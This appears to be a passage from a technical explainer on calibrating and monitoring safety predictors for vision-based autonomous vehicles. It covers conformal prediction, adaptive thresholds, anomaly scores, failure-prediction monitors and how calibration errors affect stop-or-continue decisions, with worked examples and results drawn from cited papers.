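| Step | Time (ms) |
| --- | --- |
| Safety predictor, one view | 1.5 |
| Safety predictor, nine views | 14.4 |
| Rebuilding 100 frames for the perception score | 52.4 |
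| World model's forecast | 173.7 |
| Repeated forecasts with dropout for the dynamics score | 279.4 |
| DAC's search for similar frames | 19.5 |
| Full method, total | 524.7 |

The full method takes more than half a second per prediction, which is too slow for a camera that delivers ten frames a second. Mao and colleagues propose running the predictor with its nine views on every frame, which takes about 15 milliseconds, and updating the anomaly scores separately every ten frames. Computing the scores would then take about 33 milliseconds per frame on average. At ten frames a second, however, a score could be a second old when the system uses it.

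The paper's results suggest simplifying the system by leaving out the dynamics score. The predictor works directly on images, so the system would no longer need forecasts from the world model. The nine views and the perception score together take about 67 milliseconds, and the average ECE would still be 0.116. Rebuilding only the newest frame and keeping a running average would save most of that time.

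In every recording, the controller drove the car without using the corrected confidence, and Mao and colleagues leave the connection between the controller and the safety predictor to future work. More analysis of the same recordings cannot show how the car would behave with the two connected, because a car that slowed down or stopped when confidence was low would have followed a different path, and its camera would have recorded different images from then on.

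## Statistical guarantees when conditions change

The DonkeyCar results describe particular recordings, and nothing guarantees a similar calibration error under an untested fault. Conformal prediction, a family of statistical methods, does provide guarantees. It works with almost any model and assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed, but in its standard form it requires future cases to resemble the held-out ones.

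### From held-out errors to a guarantee

Suppose a network predicts the car's safety margin one second ahead, meaning its distance in centimetres from the point where it would count as unsafe. An engineer runs the network on nine held-out cases, each from a separate recording, and subtracts the actual margin from the predicted one. A positive error means that the car was closer to that point than predicted. From lowest to highest, the errors are −6, −4, −1, 0, 1, 2, 4, 7 and 12.

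The engineer wants a threshold that the next error will exceed at most 20% of the time. With $n$ held-out errors and a tolerated miss rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the $k$-th smallest error, where

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up. Here $k$ is 8, so the threshold is 7 cm. If the network now predicts a margin of 10 cm, the engineer can report that the margin will be at least 3 cm, and such reports will be right at least 80% of the time.

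The guarantee follows from exchangeability, which means that every order of the held-out cases and the new one is equally likely. Ignoring ties, the new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the ten errors, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of being no larger than the eighth-smallest held-out error. Independent draws from the same conditions are exchangeable, but consecutive frames from one drive are not, because neighbouring frames resemble each other.

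The 80% is an average over all kinds of cases, so coverage, the share of cases in which the stated bound holds, could be 95% on straights and 65% on bends.

Suppose someone then darkens the room. The network still predicts the same margins, but the controller steers worse, and every error grows by 8 cm. The nine errors would become 2, 4, 7, 8, 9, 10, 12, 15 and 20, with only three within the 7 cm threshold. A bound that should hold 80% of the time would hold about a third of the time. The engineer would get no warning, because the threshold depends only on errors recorded with the lights on.

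Lin, Kaur and colleagues (2025) measured such failures on two simulated cars in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, with a target coverage of 90%. For a car steering through a hallway by lidar, ordinary conformal prediction covered 92% of cases in familiar conditions and 72% when the lidar readings were very noisy. For a race car, it covered 83% with one other vehicle on the road, as in training, and 64% with up to five. The race car's coverage was below target even in familiar conditions, probably because the moments of a drive come in sequence and are not exchangeable with the held-out cases.

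They also tried robust conformal prediction, which raises the threshold in advance to allow for a limited shift. Even in nominally familiar conditions, the shift they measured was larger than the method permits at a 90% target, and coverage was only 36 to 52%. The size of the shift doesn't fully explain the low coverage, because a raised threshold should cover at least as many cases as the ordinary threshold computed from the same held-out errors. There may also be an error in the implementation.

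### Guarantees for safety probabilities

Nobody can observe the true probability of staying safe for a single frame, so a safety predictor's error on one frame can't be calculated or ranked. *How Safe Am I Given What I See?*, a 2024 conference paper by Mao and colleagues, ranks the errors of group averages instead.

They first calibrate the predictor with each of seven standard methods, including temperature scaling and isotonic regression, and keep the version with the lowest ECE. They then sort a separate validation set by output and divide it into ten bins of equal size. For the racing car, they draw 1,000 cases at random from a bin, with replacement, and compute the gap between the average output and the share of safe outcomes. They repeat this 200 times, and for 95% coverage the bound $c$ is the 191st smallest gap. If the output is 0.90 and $c$ is 0.03 for its bin, the system reports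 a safety probability between 0.87 and 0.93.

The theorem guarantees that another batch drawn in the same way has at least a 95% probability of having a gap of at most $c$. This guarantee doesn't extend to the next frame, because frames in one bin can have very different chances of staying safe and the theorem covers only their average. Strictly, it also covers only new batches drawn from the same validation data. Only testing can show whether the bound holds for fresh recordings, even if the lighting stays the same.

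The experiments used two simulations, a racing car that must stay on its track and a cart that must keep a pole within 6 degrees of upright. The test data came from the same conditions as the training data. The table gives results from Mao and colleagues' extended version for a recurrent network that predicts safety directly from recent images. The last column shows the false positive rate, the share of unsafe outcomes that the network labelled "safe".

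| System | Steps ahead | ECE before calibration | ECE after | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racing car | 20 | 0.025 | 0.003 | 3.4% |
| Racing car | 100 | 0.187 | 0.013 | 30.4% |
| Racing car | 200 | 0.251 | 0.018 | 37.8% |
| Cart and pole | 3 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| Cart and pole | 27 | 0.160 | 0.007 | 20.8% |

Calibration removed more than 90% of the error at the longer horizons, where the false positive rates were also highest.

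On test data, the bounds contained the actual gap 97.7% of the time for the racing car and 95.9% for the cart, compared with a target of 95%. The bound for the racing car averaged 0.092 overall, but about 0.016 for networks that predict safety directly and 0.245 for those that forecast future images first. For one of the forecasting networks, the bound at 200 steps was 0.41, so a probability of 0.60 would come with a range from 0.19 to 1, which is of little use even if the bound is valid.

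The conference paper gives average bounds of 0.022 and 0.0041, but the extended version gives 0.092 and 0.041. Taken literally, the conference paper's rank formula would pick the 96th smallest of 200 gaps instead of the 191st, so the bound would hold for a new batch only about 48% of the time. In the extended version, the same forecasting network has an ECE of 0.001 and a Brier score of 0.43 at 200 steps. Under the usual definitions these cannot both be right, since a calibrated predictor never has a Brier score above 0.25. The figures for the direct predictors don't have this problem.

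### Adapting to distorted images

In *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025), Mao and colleagues added a physical Donkey car and a method for handling one kind of distribution shift. The car drives on a two-lane track and is safe while it stays in the right lane. For a network that predicts safety directly from images, calibration reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.066 to 0.029 at 30 steps and from 0.280 to 0.075 at 90 steps. The false positive rates were 26% and 43%. The conformal bounds averaged 0.063 and contained the actual gap 98.5% of the time.

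The prediction system itself causes the shift. Some versions use a world model to forecast future images, and a second network, the evaluator, labels each one safe or unsafe. The evaluator was trained on real images, but the forecasts are often blurred or distorted. Labelling many distorted images by hand would be impractical, so the method uses unsupervised domain adaptation, adapting the evaluator to each image without a label.

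The system makes several altered copies of the image, for example by rotating it or changing its contrast, and averages the evaluator's outputs. It then adjusts the evaluator's weights by one small step to reduce the entropy of that average, and uses the adjusted evaluator to label the image. If two copies get safety probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the average is 0.7, and the step moves the average towards 1.

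They tested the evaluators on 500 forecast images per system that showed strong distortion and that people had labelled. These are the false positive rates:

| System | Normal images, no adaptation | Normal images, adapted | Distorted images, no adaptation | Distorted images, adapted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racing car | 0.4% | 0.6% | 52.8% | 7.1% |
| Cart and pole | 0.5% | 1.3% | 21.5% | 16.7% |
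| Donkey car | 2.7% | 3.2% | 18.3% | 9.2% |

Adaptation reduced false positives on distorted images in every case, but performed slightly worse on normal ones. Reducing entropy also makes the evaluator more confident, whereas anomaly-informed calibration lowers confidence on unusual images. The added confidence helps when the adapted label is right and does harm when it is wrong. The tests on distorted images measured the labels but not the calibration of the probabilities, so they don't show which effect is larger.

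The distortions also differ from a dark room or a worn servo because those change what the car does. Mao and colleagues rely on the conformal bounds for unfamiliar driving situations, and expect the intervals to widen as the predictor becomes less certain. However, each bin's bound is fixed after validation, so a dark frame and a bright frame with the same output get the same interval.

### Moving the threshold after each outcome

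Gibbs and Candès (2021) removed the need for exchangeability in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. Their method adjusts the threshold whenever an outcome becomes known. Let $\alpha$ be the target miss rate and $\alpha_t$ the rate used to set the threshold at step $t$. If the outcome falls outside the predicted range, $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The update is

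$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t).$$

In the experiments, $\alpha$ was 0.1 and the step size $\gamma$ was 0.005. A miss then lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which moves the threshold from the 90th percentile of past errors to the 90.45th. A hit raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The guarantee needs no assumption about the data. If $\alpha_t$ falls below 0, the method uses an infinite threshold, so the next outcome must be a hit and $\alpha_t$ must rise. Therefore $\alpha_t$ can never fall below $-\gamma$. Adding up the updates over $T$ steps gives

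$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha \;=\; \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma T} \;\le\; \frac{\alpha_1+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

If $\alpha_1$ is also 0.1, the right-hand side is $21/T$. The miss rate is then at most 12.1% after 1,000 predictions and at most 10.2% after 10,000, regardless of any changes in the lighting, lens or steering.

But this guarantee applies only to the average over the whole drive. Suppose the first 500 predictions are all hits. The rate $\alpha_t$ rises to 0.35, which makes the threshold much less conservative. If the lights then go out, the next 78 predictions can all be misses before the threshold becomes infinite. At ten frames a second, that is nearly eight seconds of driving with every prediction wrong, yet the overall miss rate would be 13.5%, just within the guaranteed 13.6%. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes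 average coverage over a stream as a weaker guarantee than the usual one.

A larger step size would shorten the run of misses but make the threshold fluctuate more in normal driving. The update also requires knowing what actually happened. A system can't check a prediction 50 steps ahead until 50 steps later, and a DonkeyCar without its overhead camera could not check it at all.

### A monitor that learns new conditions

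Lin and colleagues built the adaptive update into a monitor that predicts collisions. The monitor uses the car's last five positions, speeds and headings to forecast the next five. It then calculates how far the car will stay from the nearest obstacle and subtracts a required distance to get a margin. If the margin is smaller than the current threshold, the monitor raises an alarm. Five steps later, it compares the predicted margin with the real one and updates the threshold.

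A threshold that adapts to large errors tends to become very conservative, which causes false alarms. To reduce these, the monitor also saves the stretches of driving where its forecast was poor, groups similar ones together and trains a new forecasting network for each group. While driving, it picks the network whose training data best match the car's recent movements. It keeps the old networks because a network retrained on difficult corners became worse on the straights.

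The next table gives each monitor's recall (collisions predicted) and precision (correct alarms). The hallway car's lidar normally has 21 rays.

| Monitor | Five rays missing, recall | Five rays missing, precision | Noisy lidar, recall | Noisy lidar, precision | Up to five other vehicles, recall | Up to five other vehicles, precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecast alone | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.71 |
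| Ordinary conformal | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Adaptive conformal | 0.56 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| Adaptive conformal with learning | 0.94 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.59 |

The full monitor predicted at least 94% of collisions in all three conditions, on average 4.8 to 4.9 steps ahead out of a maximum of five. But with up to five other vehicles, four in ten of its alarms were false.

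With five rays missing, adaptive conformal prediction met its coverage target but missed 44% of the collisions, no better than the ordinary version. A coverage guarantee may therefore be a poor guide to accidents, because coverage counts every moment of the drive equally and most moments are easy. The permitted 10% of misses can be concentrated in the corners, where the forecasts were worst and the car was most likely to crash. Nearly all the improvement in recall came from the new forecasting networks, which needed recorded outcomes from the new conditions and so could not have helped the first time a lidar lost its rays.

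The monitor also has an easier task than a safety predictor that uses only images. Lin and colleagues assume that it has error-free data on the map, the obstacles and the car's own state. The missing rays and noise affected the controller but not the monitor's data. If a monitor had to estimate the car's position from a dark camera frame, there could be errors in both its forecast and the outcome it uses to update its threshold.

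### Where an anomaly score helps

An anomaly score can make conformal prediction more selective if some held-out frames come from unusual conditions. In the earlier example, the threshold from the nine bright frames was 7 cm. If the engineer also had the nine dark frames, their eighth smallest error would give a threshold of 15 cm. The system could use the score to choose the threshold, so a predicted margin of 10 cm would be enough in the light but not in the dark. The guarantee would hold separately for frames with low scores and frames with high scores if new frames in each group are exchangeable with the held-out frames in that group.

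Instead of choosing between groups, an engineer can give more weight to held-out cases that resemble the current conditions. Gibbs and Candès note that this restores the guarantee only if the change is a covariate shift and the weights are accurate. A steering bias or an unrecorded dark room therefore causes the same problems here as it does for reweighting in ordinary calibration.

A score $s$ can also widen the interval even when the held-out set contains no unusual cases. One way is to divide each held-out error by $1+s$, find the threshold as before, and multiply it by $1+s$ for the new frame. The ranking argument still holds, so coverage in familiar conditions stays at 80% or more. If all the bright frames have a score of 0 and a dark frame has a score of 1, the threshold doubles to 14 cm in the dark. That would cover seven of the nine invented dark errors, which is close to the target,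 but only by luck, because the bright recordings don't determine whether the threshold should double or triple.

Confidence should sometimes stay the same when conditions change. Lin and colleagues tested the controller of another cart and pole with different pole masses, pole lengths and strengths of gravity. Many of these changes made the cart's movements look very unlike the training data, but the controller still kept the pole upright. A monitor that treated every anomaly as dangerous would have raised many unnecessary alarms.

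### Two worlds with the same images

No score can close this gap by itself, as two hypothetical worlds show. Both have the same recordings with the lights on, including what happened to the car, and the same dark images. In world A, the controller copes with the dark and every dark frame precedes a safe outcome, while in world B it fails and every dark frame precedes an unsafe one.

An engineer who has only the recordings with the lights on will build the same predictor, anomaly score and calibrator in both worlds. When the lights go out, the system receives the same image and must output the same probability $q$ that the car will stay safe. The correct probability is 1 in world A and 0 in world B, so the errors are

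$$1-q \quad\text{and}\quad q.$$

The errors in worlds A and B add up to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. An output of 0.98 is nearly right in world A and almost completely wrong in world B. An output of 0.5 makes the larger error as small as possible, but it is still off by 0.5 in both worlds. The system could instead report that the probability is between 0 and 1, but this is useless because it is true of every probability.

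The argument doesn't depend on the type of network or the amount of familiar data. A better anomaly score would not help, because it would be the same in both worlds. A worn servo can produce a similar situation until the car starts to drift.

Outcomes from the new conditions would distinguish the worlds. Adaptive conformal prediction uses these outcomes, so it can offer a guarantee under any shift, but it has to make mistakes in world B before it can respond. Without outcomes, a method needs an assumption that excludes one of the worlds. Anomaly-informed calibration assumes that images with equal outputs and equal anomaly scores carry about the same risk. An engineer can test this assumption for a particular fault by recording what the car does under that fault, but cannot derive it from normal driving.

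## When a corrected confidence changes a decision

Suppose a car stops whenever its estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold, which depends on the consequences of stopping and of failing. Correcting the estimate changes what the car does only if it moves the estimate across that threshold.

### The cost of a stop and the cost of a failure

Let a failure cost $F$ and a stop cost $S$, and suppose for now that stopping always prevents the failure. If $p$ is the probability of staying safe, continuing has an expected cost of $(1-p)F$, and stopping costs $S$ whatever $p$ is. Continuing is cheaper when

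$$(1-p)F < S, \quad \text{or} \quad p > 1-\frac{S}{F}.$$

For classifiers, the same rule is called Chow's rule. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives a form of the rule that accepts a prediction if its probability of being correct is at least $1-c$, where $c$ is the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error.

In the dark room, the predictor's raw output was 0.98. In the earlier worked example, the base temperature lowered it to 0.93 and the full anomaly correction to 0.69. The decision depends on the cost ratio:

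| $F/S$ | Threshold | Raw, 0.98 | Base temperature only, 0.93 | With anomaly score, 0.69 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.50 | continue | continue | continue |
| 10 | 0.90 | continue | continue | stop |
| 100 | 0.99 | stop | stop | stop |

At a ratio of 2, no temperature can change the decision, because the threshold is 0.5. At a ratio of 100, the car stops even without the correction. For this frame, the anomaly score changes the decision only if a failure is between about 3 and 14 times as bad as a stop.

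If 60% of such frames turn out safe and the ratio is 10, continuing causes an average loss equal to that of four stops, so stopping reduces the loss by the equivalent of three stops. The corrected confidence of 0.69 is still 9 points too high, but this error doesn't change the decision, because 0.60 and 0.69 are both below the 0.9 threshold for continuing.

If a stop prevents only a fraction $e$ of failures, the threshold becomes $1 - S/(eF)$. With $F/S = 10$ and $e = 0.5$, it falls from 0.9 to 0.8 because there is less to gain from stopping. The harm an error causes also depends on the situation. Ferreira and colleagues describe research in which an obstacle detector's errors were dangerous only at certain speeds and distances from other vehicles. A car with a single predictor could therefore use a threshold of 0.9 at walking pace and 0.99 at full speed.

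### A threshold that moves with the anomaly score

A fixed threshold $\tau$ on the corrected confidence is equivalent to a moving threshold on the raw one. With a temperature $T(s)$ that depends on the anomaly score $s$,

$$\sigma\!\left(\frac{z}{T(s)}\right) > \tau \quad \text{exactly when} \quad z > T(s)\,\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}.$$

For $\tau = 0.9$, the logarithm is 2.197. The table shows what the car needs to continue under the exponential rule from the earlier example, with a base temperature of 1.5 and a weight of 1.2.

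| Anomaly score | Temperature | Logit needed | Raw confidence needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.50 | 3.30 | 0.964 |
| 0.25 | 2.02 | 4.45 | 0.988 |
| 0.5 | 2.73 | 6.00 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 4.98 | 10.94 | 0.99998 |

For most networks, the last row comes close to "stop whenever the input is unusual". (A network with extremely large logits would be an exception, since a logit of 14 still passes.)

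A mild anomaly can stop the car. An output of 0.98 passes only while the anomaly score is below about 0.14, which is 0.28 standard deviations above normal on the scale that Mao and colleagues use, where 1 means two standard deviations above normal. If the raw scores in normal driving followed a bell curve, about 39% of normal frames would exceed that threshold. An engineer who chose the weight to improve calibration might not expect so many stops in good conditions.

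If a failure is at least twice as bad as a stop, the correction can add stops but never remove one, compared with the base temperature alone. At a lower ratio, the threshold is below 0.5 and the effect reverses. For example, a failure might be only 1.25 times as bad as a stop if the car would have to stop in a busy motorway lane. The threshold is then 0.2. A raw output of 0.03 becomes 0.09 with the base temperature, so the car stops, but 0.33 with the highest anomaly score, so it continues.

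At the more usual ratios, the value of the correction depends on the frames where it adds a stop. If a share $r$ of those frames would have turned out safe, each added stop lowers the loss by $(1-r)F - S$ on average. With $S = 1$ and $F = 10$, a stop in the dark room, where $r = 0.6$, lowers it by 3. If someone paints the wall beside the track, the images look unusual, but the predictor's "safe" is still right 98% of the time, so each added stop raises the loss by 0.8. Across both cases, the correction lowers the loss if at least about one in five added stops happens in the dark room.

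In the DonkeyCar recordings, about 55% of the frames with faults were safe, compared with 52.5% of the normal ones. If the only options were to stop on every faulty frame or continue on every one, stopping would be much better at a ratio of 10 (a loss of 1 per frame against 4.5) and slightly worse at a ratio of 2 (1 against 0.9). The figures for normal frames would be nearly the same. An anomaly score could still help show how far to trust the predictor's output, which ranked frames less well under the faults.

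### Unusual inputs and wrong predictions

An input can be familiar or unusual, and the network can be right or wrong about it, which gives four combinations:

| | Network right | Network wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Familiar input | A well-lit bend like hundreds in the training data | A common traffic sign that the network failed to learn |
| Unusual input | A road in stronger sunlight than any in training, which the network still reads correctly | A dog crossing the road in front of a network with no category for dogs |

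The dog example comes from Ferreira and colleagues. The traffic sign comes from Hodge and colleagues, who point out that the training settings with the best overall score may still leave a network unable to recognise one particular sign.

An alarm for unusual inputs responds correctly to the bend and the dog, but it stops the car needlessly in the strong sunlight and does not go off for the sign. A better anomaly detector would not fix either mistake, because it would still correctly classify the sunlight as unusual and the sign as familiar.

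### What a perfect anomaly detector would miss

In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) measured how much these two mistakes matter. They used classifiers trained on three sets of small pictures (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers) and paired each set with nine kinds of unfamiliar data. Three kinds contained new classes of object, three were brightened, blurred or pixelated copies of the test images, and three were adversarial attacks. With two network architectures, this made 54 test cases.

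The researchers knew where each image came from, so they could simulate a perfect anomaly detector, which rejects every unfamiliar image and accepts every familiar one. They then measured the share of the classifier's errors that the detector caught. Even with new classes, where every prediction on an unfamiliar image is wrong by definition, the median share was below 93%, because the classifier also misclassified some familiar images, which the detector accepted. With altered images and adversarial attacks, the share was even lower, and the detector also rejected many correct predictions.

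Their brightness example shows why. A 34-layer network classified 93.7% of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The table shows its accuracy on brightened copies and what a perfect detector would achieve on equal numbers of original and brightened images, calculated from these figures.

| Brightness factor | Accuracy | Share of all errors caught | Share of rejected images that were errors |
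| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 80.4% | 76% | 20% |
| 3 | 55.2% | 88% | 45% |
| 4 | 37.9% | 91% | 62% |

At a brightening factor of 2, four out of five rejections would be unnecessary. An equal mix of familiar and brightened images also makes the detector look better. If only one image in ten were brightened by a factor of 3, most errors would occur on familiar images, and even a perfect detector would catch only 44% of all errors. A car that usually drives in ordinary conditions is closer to the one-in-ten case.

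Guérin and colleagues conclude that good results in anomaly detection can give a false impression of safety. They compared six real monitors and found that the ranking changed with the task. Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of the training images and rejects anything outside them, caught the largest share of classification errors but did not stand out at detecting unfamiliar images. A designer who chose a monitor by its anomaly detection results could therefore pick the wrong one.

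Fitting the monitor to detect errors instead of unfamiliar images can help a little. The 34-layer network misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images, which a monitor would normally treat as examples of safe input. When Guérin and colleagues removed such images before fitting a simple version of Outside-the-Box, the average share of errors caught rose from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in unnecessary rejections.

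Zhu and colleagues explain why the two tasks conflict. Two classes can be pictured as side-by-side bell curves. Most classification errors happen between the curves, where the classes overlap. Unfamiliar images can also lie far out in the outer tails, where the classifier is very confident. Chow's rule rejects images in the overlap, while a density-based detector rejects images that are rare in the training data, wherever they lie.

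In their tests on familiar CIFAR-100 images, a 110-layer network's confidence ranked correct predictions above wrong ones with an AUROC of 84.9%. The AUROC fell to 76.8% with the energy score and 69.0% with ODIN. Li and colleagues criticise such detectors for measuring odd features or low confidence instead of unfamiliarity itself. For a safety monitor, though, low confidence may be more useful to measure, at least on familiar images.

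Zhu and colleagues found that several calibration methods made errors harder to detect, because they lowered confidence in correct predictions as well as wrong ones. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) responds that a suitable calibration technique can help detect errors in certain tasks.

### How a graded correction differs from an alarm

These results are evidence against using an anomaly score as an alarm, but they apply less directly to anomaly-informed calibration, which fits the score's weight to what happened to the car. Suppose the predictor is right on 90% of normal frames. If it is also right on 90% of the distorted frames used for fitting, the weight is zero and unusual frames cause no extra stops. If it is right on 75% of them, as in the earlier example, an output of 0.98 on an unusual frame becomes 0.75. The car then stops at a cost ratio of 10 but continues at a ratio of 3,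 where the threshold is 0.67, whereas an alarm would stop it at both ratios.

This only partly answers the objection about unnecessary stops, because the painted wall and the dark room still get the same correction if their scores are equal.

A graded correction does even less for familiar inputs that the network gets wrong. Their anomaly score is zero, so the only correction comes from the base temperature, which lowers confidence equally on all familiar frames with the same output. Lowering 0.98 to 0.90 everywhere may make confidence match accuracy on average, but it doesn't identify the one frame in ten that the network gets wrong. A monitor can find that frame only if it has other information about when the network fails.

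### Predicting the missed person directly

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor on the failures of YOLOv8, a network that draws boxes around objects in photographs. The monitor predicts whether YOLOv8 has missed a person. They label an image "unsafe" if YOLOv8 misses at least one person in it, and "safe" if it finds them all. A person counts as found if the area shared by YOLOv8's box and the correct box is at least half the total area the two boxes cover.

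The monitor takes features from two networks. One is YOLOv8, and the other is DINO, a general-purpose vision network that learned from unlabelled images. The monitor combines the detector's features at three image scales and lets them draw on DINO's description of the whole picture. It then reduces each network's information to a list of 64 numbers, $a$ for the detector and $b$ for DINO, and computes

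$$s_{\text{safe}} = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

This is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Training raises it for safe images and lowers it for unsafe ones, without changing YOLOv8 or DINO. In use, the monitor accepts an image if the cosine is above a threshold. Two unrelated lists of 64 numbers usually have a cosine near zero, so the designers expect the monitor to reject an image from which neither network extracts useful features.

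They chose the threshold on held-out familiar images so that the monitor would falsely reject about 5% of safe images. The table shows the percentage of people that YOLOv8 found in the images each monitor accepted. The familiar images come from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The six unfamiliar kinds are cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather.

| Monitor | Familiar photographs | Bad weather | Sketches | Average of six unfamiliar kinds |
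| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 64.3 | 66.1 | 24.9 | 29.1 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 65.1 | 68.3 | 32.7 | 32.8 |
| Classifier on DINO features, trained on failures | 69.1 | 65.2 | 26.3 | 30.0 |
| Zimmermann and colleagues' monitor | 84.5 | 71.4 | 29.5 | 34.2 |

On familiar photographs, the share of people missed in accepted images fell from 35.7% to 15.5%. The monitor achieves this by rejecting images where the detector has probably missed someone, not by finding the missing people, so the system still needs a safe way to handle the rejected images. The nearest-neighbour distance hardly helped, with an AUROC of 0.543 for separating safe images from unsafe ones, compared with 0.929 for the new monitor. This supports Guérin and colleagues' argument, since the detector's failures on familiar photographs had little to do with unfamiliarity.

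The advantage is smaller on unfamiliar images. In bad weather, the share of people missed fell by about a sixth, and across all six kinds the detector still missed about two thirds of the people in accepted images. On sketches, the distance score outperformed the trained monitor. The paper's conclusion reports 85% for both familiar and unfamiliar images, which contradicts its detailed results. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same threshold for every kind of image, as a real system would have to. The 5% false-alarm rate therefore applies only to familiar photographs, and small differences between monitors on unfamiliar images may partly reflect how many images each rejected.

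Most of the gain on familiar photographs seems to come from combining failure labels with the detector's own features. The classifier trained on the same labels with DINO features alone reached only 69.1%. Replacing the cosine with an ordinary learned output layer lowered the result only from 84.5% to 83.7%.

Zimmermann and colleagues did not test a monitor trained on YOLOv8's bounding boxes. That comparison would be useful because Advani and colleagues found that monitors without internal features had an advantage under many definitions of a planning failure, including some that depend on road geometry those monitors were not given.

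### What each approach needs in labelled failures

| Approach | Data needed for fitting | Labelled failures needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anomaly alarm | Normal images | None, although some failures are needed to test it |
| Anomaly-informed calibration | Normal recordings with safety outcomes, and distorted copies of recordings | Enough unsafe outcomes to fit a few numbers, but none from real faults |
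| Direct failure prediction | Images with correct answers, and the network's output on each | Many, in conditions like those of use |

The DonkeyCar calibrator has 13 fitted parameters, and its calibration data include about 3,000 normal frames. The monitor for missed people has 2.6 million parameters, and its training images came from a set of 64,115 photographs with boxes around 262,465 people. A program can label the failures by comparing YOLOv8's boxes with the existing ones, but people had to draw the existing boxes.

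Failures must also be common enough to learn from. YOLOv8 missed about a third of the people in the test photographs, so the training set probably contained thousands of unsafe images. If a detector failed on one image in 10,000, collecting 1,000 failures would take ten million labelled images. Zhu and colleagues note a related problem for monitors that learn from a classifier's mistakes on its training data, because an accurate classifier may make few or none.

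Labelled failures may not exist for a rare fault such as a worn servo, in which case an anomaly score is one of the few signals available. For everyday mistakes on familiar roads, a developer with a large labelled archive would probably do better to train a monitor on the failures themselves. A system could use both, for example by giving the trained monitor an anomaly score as an extra input. The sketch results suggest that this might help on very unfamiliar images.

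### Measures that show the value of a decision

The most direct measure is the average cost of the decisions a system would have made on test data. A safety predictor can have a lower ECE and still lead to decisions with a higher average cost. In this invented example, half the frames have a 98% chance of being safe and the other half have an 85% chance. Costs are per frame, with $S = 1$.

| Predictor | Output, safer half | Output, other half | ECE | Cost, $F = 5$ | Cost, $F = 10$ |
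| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cautious | 0.93 | 0.75 | 0.075 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Nearly calibrated | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.030 | 0.43 | 0.85 |

When $F = 10$, the threshold is 0.9. The nearly calibrated predictor overestimates safety in the second half by only 6 points, but this puts its confidence above the threshold, so the car continues when it should stop. The cautious predictor's errors are larger, but it still leads to the best decision. When $F = 5$, the threshold is 0.8 and the nearly calibrated predictor is better. Each predictor's ECE is the same for both values of $F$, because ECE doesn't depend on costs.

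Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, proved that this is a general problem. The cost of a set of decisions is a sum over frames, so changing the output on one frame has the same effect on the total whatever the outputs on the others. The ECE lacks this property because raising one output might improve the average in its bin or make it worse, depending on the other frames there. Therefore, no mixture of cost ratios gives an average cost that ranks predictors in the same order as the ECE.

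The Brier score and the log loss do correspond to such mixtures. In the notation used here, the Brier score gives equal weight to every threshold between 0 and 1. The log loss gives a threshold $\tau$ a weight of

$$\frac{1}{\tau(1-\tau)},$$

which is 4 at a threshold of 0.5, about 11 at 0.9 and about 101 at 0.99. Accuracy counts only the threshold of 0.5. Schneider and colleagues recommend choosing the weights to suit the decisions that people expect to make. For a car, that could mean weighting only cost ratios from 5 to 100, instead of including cases where a stop costs nearly as much as a crash.

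Their evidence from practical cases is weaker than the proof. In a test on a wind farm's bids in an electricity market, they compared each measure's ranking of models with the ranking by earnings, scoring agreement from −1 to 1. The median agreement was −0.24 for the ECE and 0.16 for their own measures, and results varied widely between test sets.

The ECE does tell a decision-maker something, as *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out, because it limits how much a person can lose by trusting the probabilities. Suppose the output is $q$ and the true share of safe outcomes at that output is $c$. The car makes the wrong choice only if the threshold $\tau$ lies between them, and the extra cost is then

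$$F\,|c-\tau| \le F\,|c-q|.$$

Averaged over all frames, the extra loss is at most $F$ times the ECE, ignoring the effects of binning. This limit is loose. The full DonkeyCar method has an average ECE of 0.116 under the faults, so if a failure counts as ten stops, the limit is 1.16 stops per frame, which is worse than always stopping (one stop per frame). The ECE would have to be 0.01 for the limit to fall to a tenth of a stop per frame.

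Other researchers have looked for calibration measures that better reflect the effect of miscalibration on decisions. *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* (2025) proposes cutoff calibration error, which is efficient to estimate from data and gives guarantees for decisions based on a threshold. Isotonic regression keeps this error within a known limit, but Platt scaling can fail to control it even with unlimited data. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) derives a formula for how much miscalibration worsens decisions, and finds that it predicts the benefit of recalibration more accurately than common measures do.

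Ferrer and Ramos go further and argue that good calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for probabilities to be useful. The example above supports this, at least when the costs are known. Calibration matters more when the costs are unknown or when people with different costs will use the same output, because each person can then apply the threshold that suits them.

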